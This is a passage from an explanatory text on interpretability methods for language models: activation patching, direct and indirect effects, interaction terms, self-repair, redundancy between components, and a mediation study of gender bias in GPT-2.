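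Probabilities have a different weakness because they cannot fall below zero. GPT-2 small has two heads that make the correct name less likely in the test with John and Mary. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name had an average probability of only 0.03, so patching could lower it by no more than that on average. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average, which here meant below −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so they missed it using probability, but they detected it using the logit difference.

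The choice of metric can also change where an effect appears. On factual prompts with word swaps, Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP effects at the last token of the subject added up to 4.3 times those at the middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.2 times when they measured the logit difference. They recommend the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally. For the same reason, it cannot detect a component that makes the model produce a name without favoring any particular one.

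### Restoring, removing and the meaning of "indirect effect"

Restoring a component means putting its clean value into the corrupted run, which tests whether that value is enough to bring the answer back. Removing a component means putting its corrupted value into the clean run, which tests whether the model can still produce the answer without the clean value. The results can differ when one component can compensate for another or when components depend on each other.

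Researchers use the term "indirect effect" for both, and for other quantities besides. For example, let x be the clean prompt and x* the corrupted one, and suppose the outcome is 10 on the clean run and 2 on the corrupted run. Restoring a certain head raises the corrupted run to 3, and removing it lowers the clean run to 6. The head's indirect effect then depends on whose formula we use:

| Source | Formula | Value |
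|---|---|---|
| Pearl | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*) | 1 |
| Causal tracing | Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*) | 1 |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Y(x*, Z(x)) / Y(x*) − 1 | 0.5 |
| Vaidvanathan and colleagues | Y(x) − Y(x, Z(x*)) | 4 |
| Mueller and colleagues | Y(x) − Y(x, z), for any substitute value z | 4 if z is Z(x*) |

Causal tracing, a form of patching for factual prompts, corrupts the subject with noise and restores clean values. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (Modica, Landin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for causal tracing and applies the method to a model that accepts spoken questions. The formula matches Pearl's because it treats the corrupted prompt as the reference. With the clean prompt as the reference, Pearl's formula would give 6 − 10 = −4.

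Like Steen and Vansteelandt, Vaidvanathan and colleagues use the name "natural indirect effect" for the total indirect effect. They chose this convention because removing a component is now the more common way to measure its importance. The formula in the survey by Mueller and colleagues is the most general, because it allows the substitute value to be an average or zero. It also subtracts the patched outcome from the unpatched one, the reverse of Pearl's order, so applying it to the "nurse" prompt with a value from the "man" prompt would give Pearl's natural indirect effect with the opposite sign.

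### Approximating patches with gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, which is expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from a single backward pass, the calculation that computes gradients during training. The gradient ∇Y shows how fast the outcome would change if each internal value changed slightly. Multiplying it by the actual change in a component's output gives the estimate:

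estimated effect = ∇Y · δ, where δ = Z(x) − Z(x*)

For GPT-2 small, a pair of prompts then takes two forward passes and one backward pass instead of over a hundred runs.

The gradient-based estimate assumes that the network's response is linear. Suppose Y = z² and a patch moves z from 1 to 3. The true effect is 8, because Y rises from 1 to 9. The gradient at z = 1 is 2 and z changes by 2, so the estimate is 4, half the true effect.

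Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared estimates from attribution patching with exact patching in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In the test with John and Mary, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was 15% to 22% of the range of true effects. On factual prompts, it was 42% to 69%. The factual prompts may be an especially hard case, because Zhang and Wang corrupted them by inserting a random token from the vocabulary.

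They attribute most of the error to the way later layers respond to the patch, and correct for it with a second-order term:

corrected estimate = ∇Y · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. In the example with z², this term adds the missing 4. The correction needs only one more backward pass per component. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction reduced the error in the test with names from 19.8% to 8.4%, and to 3.5% when Zhang and Wang split the patch into five smaller steps. On factual prompts, even the five-step version reduced the error only from 53.2% to 48.7%. In a smaller model, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%.

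Researchers often use gradients to shortlist components and then patch those exactly. Zhang and Wang show that a shortlist can leave out important components. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by the gradient estimate. They suggest checking the size of the second-order term relative to the estimate. In one model, a threshold on this ratio flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) tests patching a few components exactly and using the errors in their gradient estimates to adjust the other estimates.

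### Patched states that a model would never produce

Patching puts the network in a mixed state, in which one head gives the output it would produce for a prompt containing "man" while the rest of the network processes "nurse". The definition of the natural indirect effect (NIE) requires this mixture, but there may be no real prompt that produces it. If so, the network's response may reveal little about how it normally works.

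Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how patching can produce unnatural states. Suppose that a model's natural states have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Patching the first coordinate of the state (r, 0) into the state (0, r) produces (r, r), which is about 1.4r from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Patching single coordinates will eventually produce unnatural states unless the natural region is a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. Grant and colleagues also tested three common types of intervention on real models, and all three produced states that differed measurably from natural ones.

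Swapping words instead of adding noise makes both prompts natural, but the patched run still combines activations from two different sentences.

An unnatural state is harmless if the later layers ignore whatever is unnatural about it. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how such a state can mislead researchers. The network assigns inputs to class A or class B. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second of its three hidden units but never the third, and class B inputs activate none. The researchers added the average difference between the two classes to class B states, a common way to test whether a direction represents the class. The network switched to class A every time, but for one of the two class B states it switched only because the patch activated the third unit. The experiment therefore appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class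 A, even though natural inputs never activate that unit.

This example proves that the problem can occur, but not how often it affects published results. Grant and colleagues have no general test for harmful cases. They offer a partial remedy for methods that learn which subspace to patch, which is to penalize patched states that differ from natural ones. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the states closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. The researchers warn that this reduces the risk of activating unused routes but doesn't eliminate it.

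### Testing whether an effect exceeds chance

A patching effect is exact for any one pair of prompts, so the average effect varies by chance only because of which prompts are chosen. This variation matters more when a study searches many components. If none of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small had a real average effect, testing each one at the 5% level would still flag about seven of them as significant.

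When Xu and colleagues searched for the attention heads involved in inferring concepts, they used a permutation test to account for testing many heads at once. The test assumes that if a head had no real effect, its measured effects would be as likely to be positive as negative. They multiplied each observed effect by +1 or −1 at random, recorded the largest resulting effect across all heads, and repeated this 5,000 times. A head counted as significant only if its observed effect exceeded 95% of these maximum values. Comparing every head with the maximum keeps the chance of even one false positive in the whole search at about 5%.

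When Xu and colleagues scrambled the examples in the prompt, the significant heads were mostly in layers 17 to 40 of the 80-layer model. When they scrambled the final description instead, significant heads appeared from the middle layers to the last. The test selects only heads that help the right answer when restored, so it leaves out heads that work against that answer.

Zhang and Nanda's cutoff of two standard deviations compares each head with the others, so it finds outliers and can miss a head that matters if many others matter too. Statistical significance has the opposite weakness, because even a tiny effect becomes significant with enough prompts. Judging whether an effect is large enough to matter requires a baseline, such as the random subspaces that Xu and colleagues patched.

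As a baseline, Finlayson and colleagues repeated the agreement experiment on GPT-2 with random weights. The total effects were close to zero, and the indirect effects had only a very small peak at layer 0. Nearly all of the indirect effect in the trained model must therefore come from training rather than from the architecture alone.

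## Why effects may not add up and causes may be missed

It is natural to expect a direct and an indirect effect to sum to the total effect, but in general they don't. Pearl proved a relation that always holds, in which one of the two changes runs backwards:

TE(x* → x) = NIE(x* → x) − NDE(x → x*)

The arrow points from the reference input to the changed one. Swapping x and x* in the definition of the NDE gives:

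NDE(x → x*) = Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x)

Subtracting this from the NIE cancels the nested counterfactual and leaves the total effect:

[Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*)] − [Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x)] = Y(x) − Y(x*)

In the drug example, giving untreated patients the extra aspirin raises the recovery rate by 0.04. Taking the drug away from treated patients who keep their aspirin lowers the rate from 0.64 to 0.26, a change of −0.38. The total effect is 0.04 − (−0.38) = 0.42.

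The relation becomes the familiar sum, TE = NDE + NIE, if reversing the change only reverses the sign of the direct effect. Pearl points out that this happens in linear models, where an effect is proportional to x − x*. The effects also add up in some nonlinear models, such as y = x² + z³, where changing z has the same effect on y whatever x is.

### The leftover term

Subtracting both natural effects from the total effect leaves the interaction term:

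INT = [Y(x, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x*))] − [Y(x*, Z(x)) − Y(x*, Z(x*))]

The first bracket is the effect of moving the mediator under the changed input, and the second is the effect of the same move under the reference input. INT is the difference between them, and TE = NDE + NIE + INT.

For a mediator that is either 0 or 1, the term has a simple form. Let p be the share of units with Z = 1 under x, and p* the share under x*. Under the independence assumption that Pearl's formulas require, each natural direct effect is a weighted average of the two controlled direct effects:

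NDE(x* → x) = (1 − p*) CDE(0) + p* CDE(1)

−NDE(x → x*) = (1 − p) CDE(0) + p CDE(1)

By Pearl's relation, the second line equals TE − NIE. Subtracting the first line from it gives:

INT = (p − p*) × [CDE(1) − CDE(0)]

So the gap is zero if the input doesn't change the mediator, or if the direct effect is the same at both mediator values. The drug raises aspirin use by 0.4, and its direct effect is 0.3 larger with aspirin than without. The product of these two numbers is the missing 0.12.

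Mittinty and Vansteelandt (2019), in *Longitudinal Mediation Analysis Using Natural Effect Models*, write the same decomposition as a regression. Let d be 1 if patients take the drug, and m be 1 if they take as much aspirin as the drug would lead them to take. The average recovery rate in the example is then 0.22 + 0.26d + 0.04m + 0.12dm. The last term is the interaction, which is nonzero only when d and m are both 1.

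### Two heads, either enough or both needed

Suppose two models each have two attention heads, A and B, which determine the answer and do not affect each other. Both heads are on in the clean run, where the answer is right (1), and off in the corrupted run, where it is wrong (0). The first model needs only one of the heads, either A or B, to get the right answer, while the second needs both.

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
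|---|---|---|
| Effect of restoring A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of removing A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Restoring effects of A and B, summed | 2 | 0 |
| Removing effects of A and B, summed | 0 | 2 |
| Total effect | 1 | 1 |

If either head is enough to produce the effect, removing one head at a time suggests that neither matters. Restoring one at a time suggests that each carries the entire effect, and a researcher who uses only this method might not notice that the other head could do the same job. If both heads are needed, restoring either one alone suggests that it doesn't matter, while removing either one suggests that it carries the entire effect. All of these measurements are correct, but it is a mistake to treat a head's effect against one particular background as its share of the total.

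If A is the mediator and B is the direct route, INT is −1 in the first network and +1 in the second. The second network is like the patient who is cured only by taking both the drug and the aspirin.

Real components are rarely so clear-cut, but the softmax alone can produce a milder version. Suppose that the logit of the right answer, relative to a single alternative, is −2 in the corrupted run, and that each of two heads adds 4. The probability of the right answer is 12% with no heads, 88% with one and 99.8% with both. Restoring one head raises it by 76 points, while removing one lowers it by 12. In logits, restoring or removing either head makes a difference of 4, and the two effects add up to the total of 8. So whether components interact depends partly on how the researcher measures the outcome.

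Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, treat these cases as logic gates: OR where either component is enough, AND where both are needed, and ADDER where each contributes separately. They prove that removing components finds complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, and that restoring components finds complete OR gates but not complete AND gates. Either method finds an ADDER.

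Some searches test connections one at a time and discard any whose removal seems harmless. Suppose connections A and B form an OR gate, so either one is enough to produce the output. A search that tests A first discards it because B still works, then keeps B because nothing else is left. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Runs that test the connections in different orders can therefore give different results for the same model.

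### Interactions hidden in patching results

Vaidvanathan and colleagues compare restoring a component with removing it. When x is the clean prompt, restoring measures Pearl's natural indirect effect (NIE), and removing measures the total indirect effect. The two differ by exactly the interaction term (INT), so the effect measured by removing, the more common method, includes the interaction but doesn't separate it out.

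Let δ_M be the change in a component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything that bypasses the component, including the other heads in its layer. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that:

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the outcome, averaged over the states between the four runs. If the outcome were z², and the component moved z by 1 while the bypass moved it by 3, INT would be 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. INT is zero when everything downstream is linear, and it is small when the two prompts are similar. Vig and colleagues changed only one word between prompts, which may be why they found that direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 nearly added up to the total effect.

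The agreement between the two rankings of attention heads varies accordingly. The rank correlation was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where one word changes from singular to plural. It was 0.603 on a gender-bias task, and 0.513 on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should continue with a number above 32. In larger models it was sometimes much lower, falling to 0.15 for the test with John and Mary in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the test with years in GPT-2 XL.

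Benchmarks for patching methods may not reveal the problem. Some use transformers whose weights the compiler Tracr generated from a short program. For 99 of 129 such programs, every interaction was effectively zero.

The detailed results come from 1,000 prompt pairs for the test with John and Mary in GPT-2 small, where the corrupted prompts used unrelated names. Earlier researchers had already worked out what 26 of the 144 heads do. Four of these heads show how differently the two methods can judge the same component, in units of the logit difference:

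| Head | Role | Restoring | Removing | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | copies the right name | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| Layer 5, head 5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Layer 8, head 6 | steers other heads away from the repeated name | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | favours the wrong name | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

The copying head ranks first of 144 by restoring but only twelfth by removing, because the rest of the model largely compensates for its absence. The head that helps detect repetition has almost no restoring effect, because the corrupted prompt repeats no name and the later heads that would use its output have no repeated name to act on. Neither ranking recovers the whole mechanism. Four backup heads rank between 4 and 12 by restoring but between 15 and 128 by removing, and eight of the nine heads that help detect repetition fall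 outside the top 26 by restoring. The restoring effect also varies widely across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the 26 heads.

Groups of heads also interact. Removing the 26 known heads together lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44 when the 26 were in place, but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 were gone. The 118 heads therefore help the model when the 26 are present, but push it toward the wrong name when they are absent.

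Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend reporting the interaction term (INT) as a diagnostic rather than trying to eliminate it, since its size shows how far a head's importance depends on the rest of the model. Reporting it takes no extra work for anyone who has already patched in both directions. A negative INT suggests that other components can do the same job as the head, and a positive INT suggests that the head depends on them.

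However, the term does not show which components are involved. Three of the backup heads have a negative INT, which would fit heads that stand in for the three main copying heads. Yet removing the copying heads changed the effect of each of these backup heads by at most 0.02. The removing effect of a different backup head, with a small INT of −0.07, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. The signs were also easier to interpret here because the heads' roles were already known. Few other behaviours have been mapped in this detail.

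### Causes that are each sufficient

Philosophers of causation studied cases like the OR gate, which they call overdetermination, long before interpretability researchers did. In an example that Mueller borrows from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so if a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither rock caused the bottle to break.

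In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock hits the bottle first, and Billy's would have hit it if hers had missed. Backup heads resemble Billy's rock. A researcher can find them by removing the heads already known to matter and checking which others become important. Simultaneous causes are harder to find because removing either alone doesn't change the outcome, so neither leads the researcher to the other.

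Mueller is concerned that the omissions are systematic. If models represent some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a search by removal will tend to miss the more redundant kinds, so its results will be biased as well as incomplete. Mueller argues that the all-or-nothing problem returns even if network effects come in degrees and a partly redundant component has some measurable effect, because researchers usually apply a cutoff to decide which components count.

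It is less certain how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that no one had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and expected that the effects of components that do the same thing would often add up. Evidence since then shows partial overlap. In the test with years, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing one early MLP module from GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 0.37 and removing another lowered it by 0.52, but removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89. Each module partly compensates for the loss of the other, though the effect of removing either one alone is still easy to detect.

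In *Start Making Sense(s)*, a 2025 study of how attention heads specialise, removing two heads from an early training checkpoint of Pythia-14M damaged its handling of ambiguous words much more than removing either one. This could reflect redundancy between the heads, or two separate effects that simply add up. By the end of training, removing one of the two did nearly as much damage as removing both.

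*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. Removing the five clearest induction heads cut the models' gain on repeated sequences by 3.6% to 63.7%, with the smallest losses in GPT-2 large and GPT-2 medium. In the four models where removing these five heads alone mattered, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the rest of a wider group was well over the effect of removing the whole group together. The same behaviour can therefore look redundant in one model and depend on several parts at once in another.

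### Later layers that compensate

Later layers can change what they do after a removal, so redundancy need not exist beforehand. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 factual prompts. They first measured how much each layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top answer when the later layers are held fixed. They then replaced that output with values from other prompts, let the later layers respond, and measured the effect on the same logit. In most layers the second measure was smaller than the first, although one would expect it to be larger because it includes any damage downstream.

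For example, when McGrath and colleagues removed the attention output of layer 18 on one prompt, the attention module of layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP modules, which normally reduce the top answer's logit, also reduced it less after the removal. Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, so dropout cannot explain this robustness.

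Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the finding to single attention heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. They found such repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss, and the model did better without the head.

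Part of this repair happens because a transformer rescales the final hidden state according to its size before computing the logits. Removing a head usually shrinks the state, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. If a head contributes 1 to a logit of 10, and removing it shrinks the state by 2%, the remaining 9 becomes about 9.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average across many layers, although they treat the figure as a rough guide.

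The rest of the repair could work in two ways, and a small removal effect means something different in each. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3. A later component may have been subtracting 0.7 in response to the head and stopped when the head was removed. The head's net contribution was then 0.3, and the removal effect is correct. Alternatively, a backup component may have been inactive until the head was removed and then added 0.7. In that case, the head contributed the full 1 in the intact model, and the removal effect understates its contribution.

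Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for the first explanation. They studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons' values in steps, from normal to the value for the opposite statement, and measured how later components responded. A backup should stay flat until the signal fails, then switch on, while a standing counterweight should respond in proportion to the change. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably and roughly linearly, with 52 of these opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it.

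The ratio of 52 to 16 may not generalize, because Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They also note that another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. But this kind of opposition seems common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and more strongly when the previous layer wrote more.

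This explanation must be incomplete, since Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, where researchers first identified backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As ten heads that retrieve information were removed one by one, the heads that suppress copying almost completely stopped doing so, and the net contribution of the backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads did not reproduce the backup response, so the backup heads must have been reacting to more than the loss of that direct input.

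### Patching in both directions and in groups

Rushing and Nanda think the damage to most studies is limited. A search for the components behind a behaviour only has to separate important ones from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. The search would still find those few even if they lost a large fraction of their measured effect. It is more likely to miss borderline components, or important ones on prompts where the repair is complete.

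Mueller's main recommendation is to patch in both directions and keep a component if either removing or restoring it has an effect. This rule finds both heads in each of the two-head networks. Chen and colleagues also use the comparison to classify components. Those that matter only when removed belong to AND gates, those that matter only when restored to OR gates, and those that matter both ways to ADDERs. The removal and restoration searches need comparable cutoffs, or some additive components will be misclassified. In language models, Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically joined backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined routes for different functions that the task required.

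Measuring the effects of both removing and restoring a component can still miss a cause. Suppose a model has three heads and gives the right answer whenever at least two are on. Removing one head from the clean run leaves two on, so the answer stays right. Restoring one head to the corrupted run leaves the other two off, so the answer stays wrong. Each head has a removing effect of 0, a restoring effect of 0 and an INT of 0, although the three together determine the answer. Their effect appears only when at least two heads are patched at once.

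Patching groups of components is the most complete remedy, but the number of groups grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 2 × 10⁴³ groups in all. A greedy search tests fewer groups by starting with the component that has the largest effect and repeatedly adding whichever one increases the effect most. It may fail at the first step if no component has an effect alone, as when a researcher restores the heads in an AND gate one at a time. The alternative is to choose groups using a hypothesis about which components share a function. Researchers did this when they removed GPT-2's copying heads together and so discovered the backup heads.

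Researchers can prevent compensation by holding later components at their clean values while removing an earlier one. This measures the earlier component's direct effect on the output. It excludes compensation, but also anything the component normally contributes through later layers, so it complements the effect measured by ordinary removal but cannot replace it.

### Chains of dependence that break

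Causes can also be missed in causal chains. Mueller warns against assuming that if A affects B and B affects C, then A affects C. In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but it would be odd to say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive, since the hiker would have lived without it.

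In this case, the input is the boulder, the mediator is ducking, and the outcome is survival. The total effect is 0, because the hiker survives with or without the boulder. The NDE is −1, because a hiker who did not duck would die. The NIE is 0, because ducking does not affect survival when there is no boulder. INT is +1, which cancels the direct effect. A researcher who looked only at the total effect would miss that the boulder can kill the hiker and that ducking prevents this.

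Mueller cites a result by Joseph Halpern that dependence carries through a chain from A to B to C if B lies on every path from A to C and A can produce every value B can take. Single neurons and attention heads in a transformer will rarely meet these conditions, because many paths bypass them. Every path does pass through a layer's full set of hidden states, but that set is too large to interpret as one unit.

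Many searches keep only components that measurably change the final output, so they can miss the steps that build an important intermediate result. Mueller gives the example of Pythia 70M, a small model that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues had traced this behaviour partly to a feature, which is a direction in a module's output that responds to a recognisable pattern. This feature was in the layer 3 attention module and promoted the next item in a sequence. Nothing led into it in their diagram, so it was unclear how the model computed it.

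Mueller repeated the search but measured effects on the activation of the layer 3 feature instead of on the final logits. This revealed the missing steps. Features in layer 0 respond to particular numbers, features in layer 1 to series of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 to increasing series. In a parallel chain, the first features respond to commas and later ones only to commas within lists of numbers. The new diagram also suggested that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numbers, although Marks and colleagues had described it as handling sequences in general.

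Measuring effects on intermediate components has drawbacks. The same search also found features that respond to numbers inside citations, probably because the sample contained many of them, and including every local influence would soon make the diagram unreadable. Mueller suggests using more varied text, so that features tied to one format fall below the cutoff, and checking the result on text that differs from the original sample in controlled ways. How much detail to keep depends on the purpose. Editing or shrinking a model may require only the components that change its output, while predicting how it will handle unfamiliar input requires at least some of the steps that lead to those components.

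## Measuring gender bias by changing words and internal states

Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to find which parts of GPT-2 carry gender stereotypes from a prompt to the model's prediction. Their conference paper, *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020), reported that a small part of the network carries most of the effect. A longer article added results on how components combine and covered more models and measures of bias. The models are small and old by today's standards, but later researchers have kept reusing the prompts and the measure.

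### The bias ratio and the three effects

The outcome is a ratio of two probabilities:

Y = P(anti-stereotypical continuation) / P(stereotypical continuation)

For "The nurse said that", the stereotypical continuation is "she", so Y is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". Y is below 1 when the model assigns more probability to the stereotypical pronoun, and above 1 when it assigns more to the other. Vig and colleagues call a model perfectly unbiased if Y is exactly 1.

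To get the changed input, they replace the profession with a word that has the opposite gender by definition. "Nurse" becomes "man", and "doctor" becomes "woman". In the running example:

Y(x*) = 3.1 / 22.4 ≈ 0.14

Y(x) = 31.5 / 2.4 ≈ 13.1

TE = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6

Each effect is a proportional change of this kind, averaged over prompts:

TE = E[Y(x) / Y(x*) − 1]

NDE = E[Y(x, Z(x*)) / Y(x*) − 1]

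NIE = E[Y(x*, Z(x)) / Y(x*) − 1]

An NIE of 0.5 means that giving a component the value it has for "man", while the prompt still contains "nurse", raises the ratio by 50%.

Vig and colleagues divide by Y(x*) because the raw ratio varies widely between sentences. After "man", "he" was from 3 to 55 times as likely as "she", depending on the rest of the prompt. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the shorter paper, objected that verbs in the prompts, such as "cried", can carry stereotypes too. The division partly answers this objection, because if "cried" favours "she" by the same factor whatever the subject, that factor appears in both Y(x) and Y(x*) and cancels out.

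### Professions and pronouns

The study used one set of prompts for neurons and another for attention heads. For neurons, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The [profession] said that" and "The [profession] was promoted because", with 169 professions to get 2,873 prompts. Crowdworkers had already rated how stereotypically male or female each profession was. The mediator is one or more entries in the hidden state of the profession word.

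To study attention heads, they adapted Winobias and Winogender, two sets of sentences that test whether stereotypes influence which person a system links a pronoun to. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" fits if "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" fits if "she" is the farmer. The outcome is the probability of "was screaming" divided by the probability of "was caring", and the intervention changes "she" to "he".

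The mediator is an attention head's weights from the pronoun to the earlier words. Patching these weights changes how much each word contributes to the pronoun's representation, but not the information it contributes. The indirect effect therefore captures the effect of shifting attention between "nurse" and "farmer". Any association between "he" and screaming that is unrelated to either profession is part of the direct effect.

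For most of their attention results, Vig and colleagues dropped every example with a negative total effect, and then the quarter of the remaining examples with the lowest total effects. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of the 160 examples in the main Winobias set and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. For a smaller, distilled version of GPT-2, which showed almost no effect on the full set, the filtering raised the average from 0.012 to 0.118.

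### Total effects and model size

| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82 million | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 0.32 | 116.0 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,558 million | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

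On the profession prompts, the model with random weights shows almost no effect, so the effect must come from training. The comparison is less clear on the pronoun prompts, where the distilled model scores 0.12 and the random one 0.07. A filter that keeps only positive effects will give even a random model a positive average.

Vig and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, perhaps because they imitate their training text more accurately. The results on the pronoun prompts mostly support this. On the profession prompts, only GPT-2 XL has a clearly larger effect than the others, and GPT-2 large has the smallest effect of the trained models.

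The effects are somewhat related to human stereotypes. On the profession prompts, the logarithm of the total effect correlated with the crowdworkers' ratings at 0.35 to 0.45. On the pronoun prompts, it correlated with the gender statistics of the occupations at only 0.17 to 0.26.

### How few components match the whole effect

In GPT-2 small, the attention heads with large indirect effects on Winobias were mostly in the middle layers. Vig and colleagues also patched groups of heads chosen by greedy search. Patching ten of the 144 heads matched the effect of patching all of them, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. In the other model sizes they tested, a similarly small share of heads was enough.

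Three of the strongest heads seem to help work out whom a pronoun refers to. One attends from the pronoun to the stereotypical candidate, another to the words just after that candidate, and the third to the other candidate. Earlier work by Vig had linked the first head to pronouns. The heads may therefore perform an ordinary grammatical task that produces a stereotyped answer when the pronoun is ambiguous.

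Vig and colleagues ranked all the neurons by their individual effects and patched the top ones together. Patching about 4% of the neurons matched the total effect, and 57% of those were in the word embeddings or the first layer. This concentration in the early layers is partly a result of the design, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is the same as changing the word. The embedding layer as a whole must therefore carry the entire effect. In later layers, a patch at "nurse" cannot change what attention has already copied to other tokens.

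Many of the remaining heads and neurons reduced the effect when Vig and colleagues added them to the patch, so it would be wrong to infer that the other 96% of neurons do nothing. A small group can match the total effect simply because it leaves out the components that reduce it.

*Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that the effect of changing neurons can far exceed the total effect of changing the word itself, so it can't be read as a share of that total. Yan, Wei and colleagues gave each neuron a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of its value to replace, then used gradients to find the group with the largest joint effect on the same profession prompts. In GPT-2 small, a group of at most 15% of the neurons had an effect of 8,655, about 77 times the effect of changing the word. The largest effect among 1,000 random groups was 2.9.

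### Which results hold by definition

Patching every neuron at the profession word has the same effect as changing the word, so the joint indirect effect of all neurons equals the total effect by definition, and the direct effect is zero. For GPT-2 small, the total and joint indirect effects are both 112.3.

By contrast, the effects of the individual neurons in that model sum to only 4.0. The gap was similarly large in the other model sizes, with 2.9 against 225.2 in GPT-2 XL. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons strengthen each other's effects.

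Much of this gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. Suppose that 400 neurons each raise the ratio by 1%, and that none of them changes what the others do. Their individual effects sum to 4.0, but together they multiply the ratio by 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54. In logits, the same effects would add up. This calculation is rough, because the published figures are averages over many prompts, but it accounts for about half of the 112.3. In the distilled model, the individual effects sum to 6.8. Compounding them would give almost 900, far above the measured 130.9, so the neurons in that model seem to have a smaller combined effect than they would if they acted independently.

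The sum is also hard to interpret because it can count the same information several times. Vig and colleagues noticed that when an entry has an effect in one layer, the entry at the same position in the next layer often has a similar effect. Each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a single signal can produce effects in several layers.

The summed effects of individual attention heads differed from their joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%, which suggests that the heads work mostly independently. In every model except the distilled one, the joint indirect effect was larger than the direct effect. For single heads, as a NeurIPS reviewer noticed, the direct effect is larger. This is expected, because when one head is the mediator, the direct effect includes everything that passes through the other 143.

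The direct and indirect effects of heads also nearly add up to the total effect. This requires a head's indirect effect to be the same whether the rest of the model processes "she" or "he". Vig and colleagues measured the indirect effect both ways for every head and every Winobias example, and fitted a line to the pairs of measurements. The slope was 1.04, the intercept 0.00 and R² 0.78. If the two measurements always agreed, the slope and R² would both be 1. They agree well on average, but less reliably for a particular head on a particular sentence.

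This kind of agreement is likely when effects are small. Changing the pronoun raised the ratio by an average of only 25% in GPT-2 small, and most smooth functions are close to linear over such a short range. The result does not show that heads would combine this way under a larger change.

### What the total effect measures besides bias

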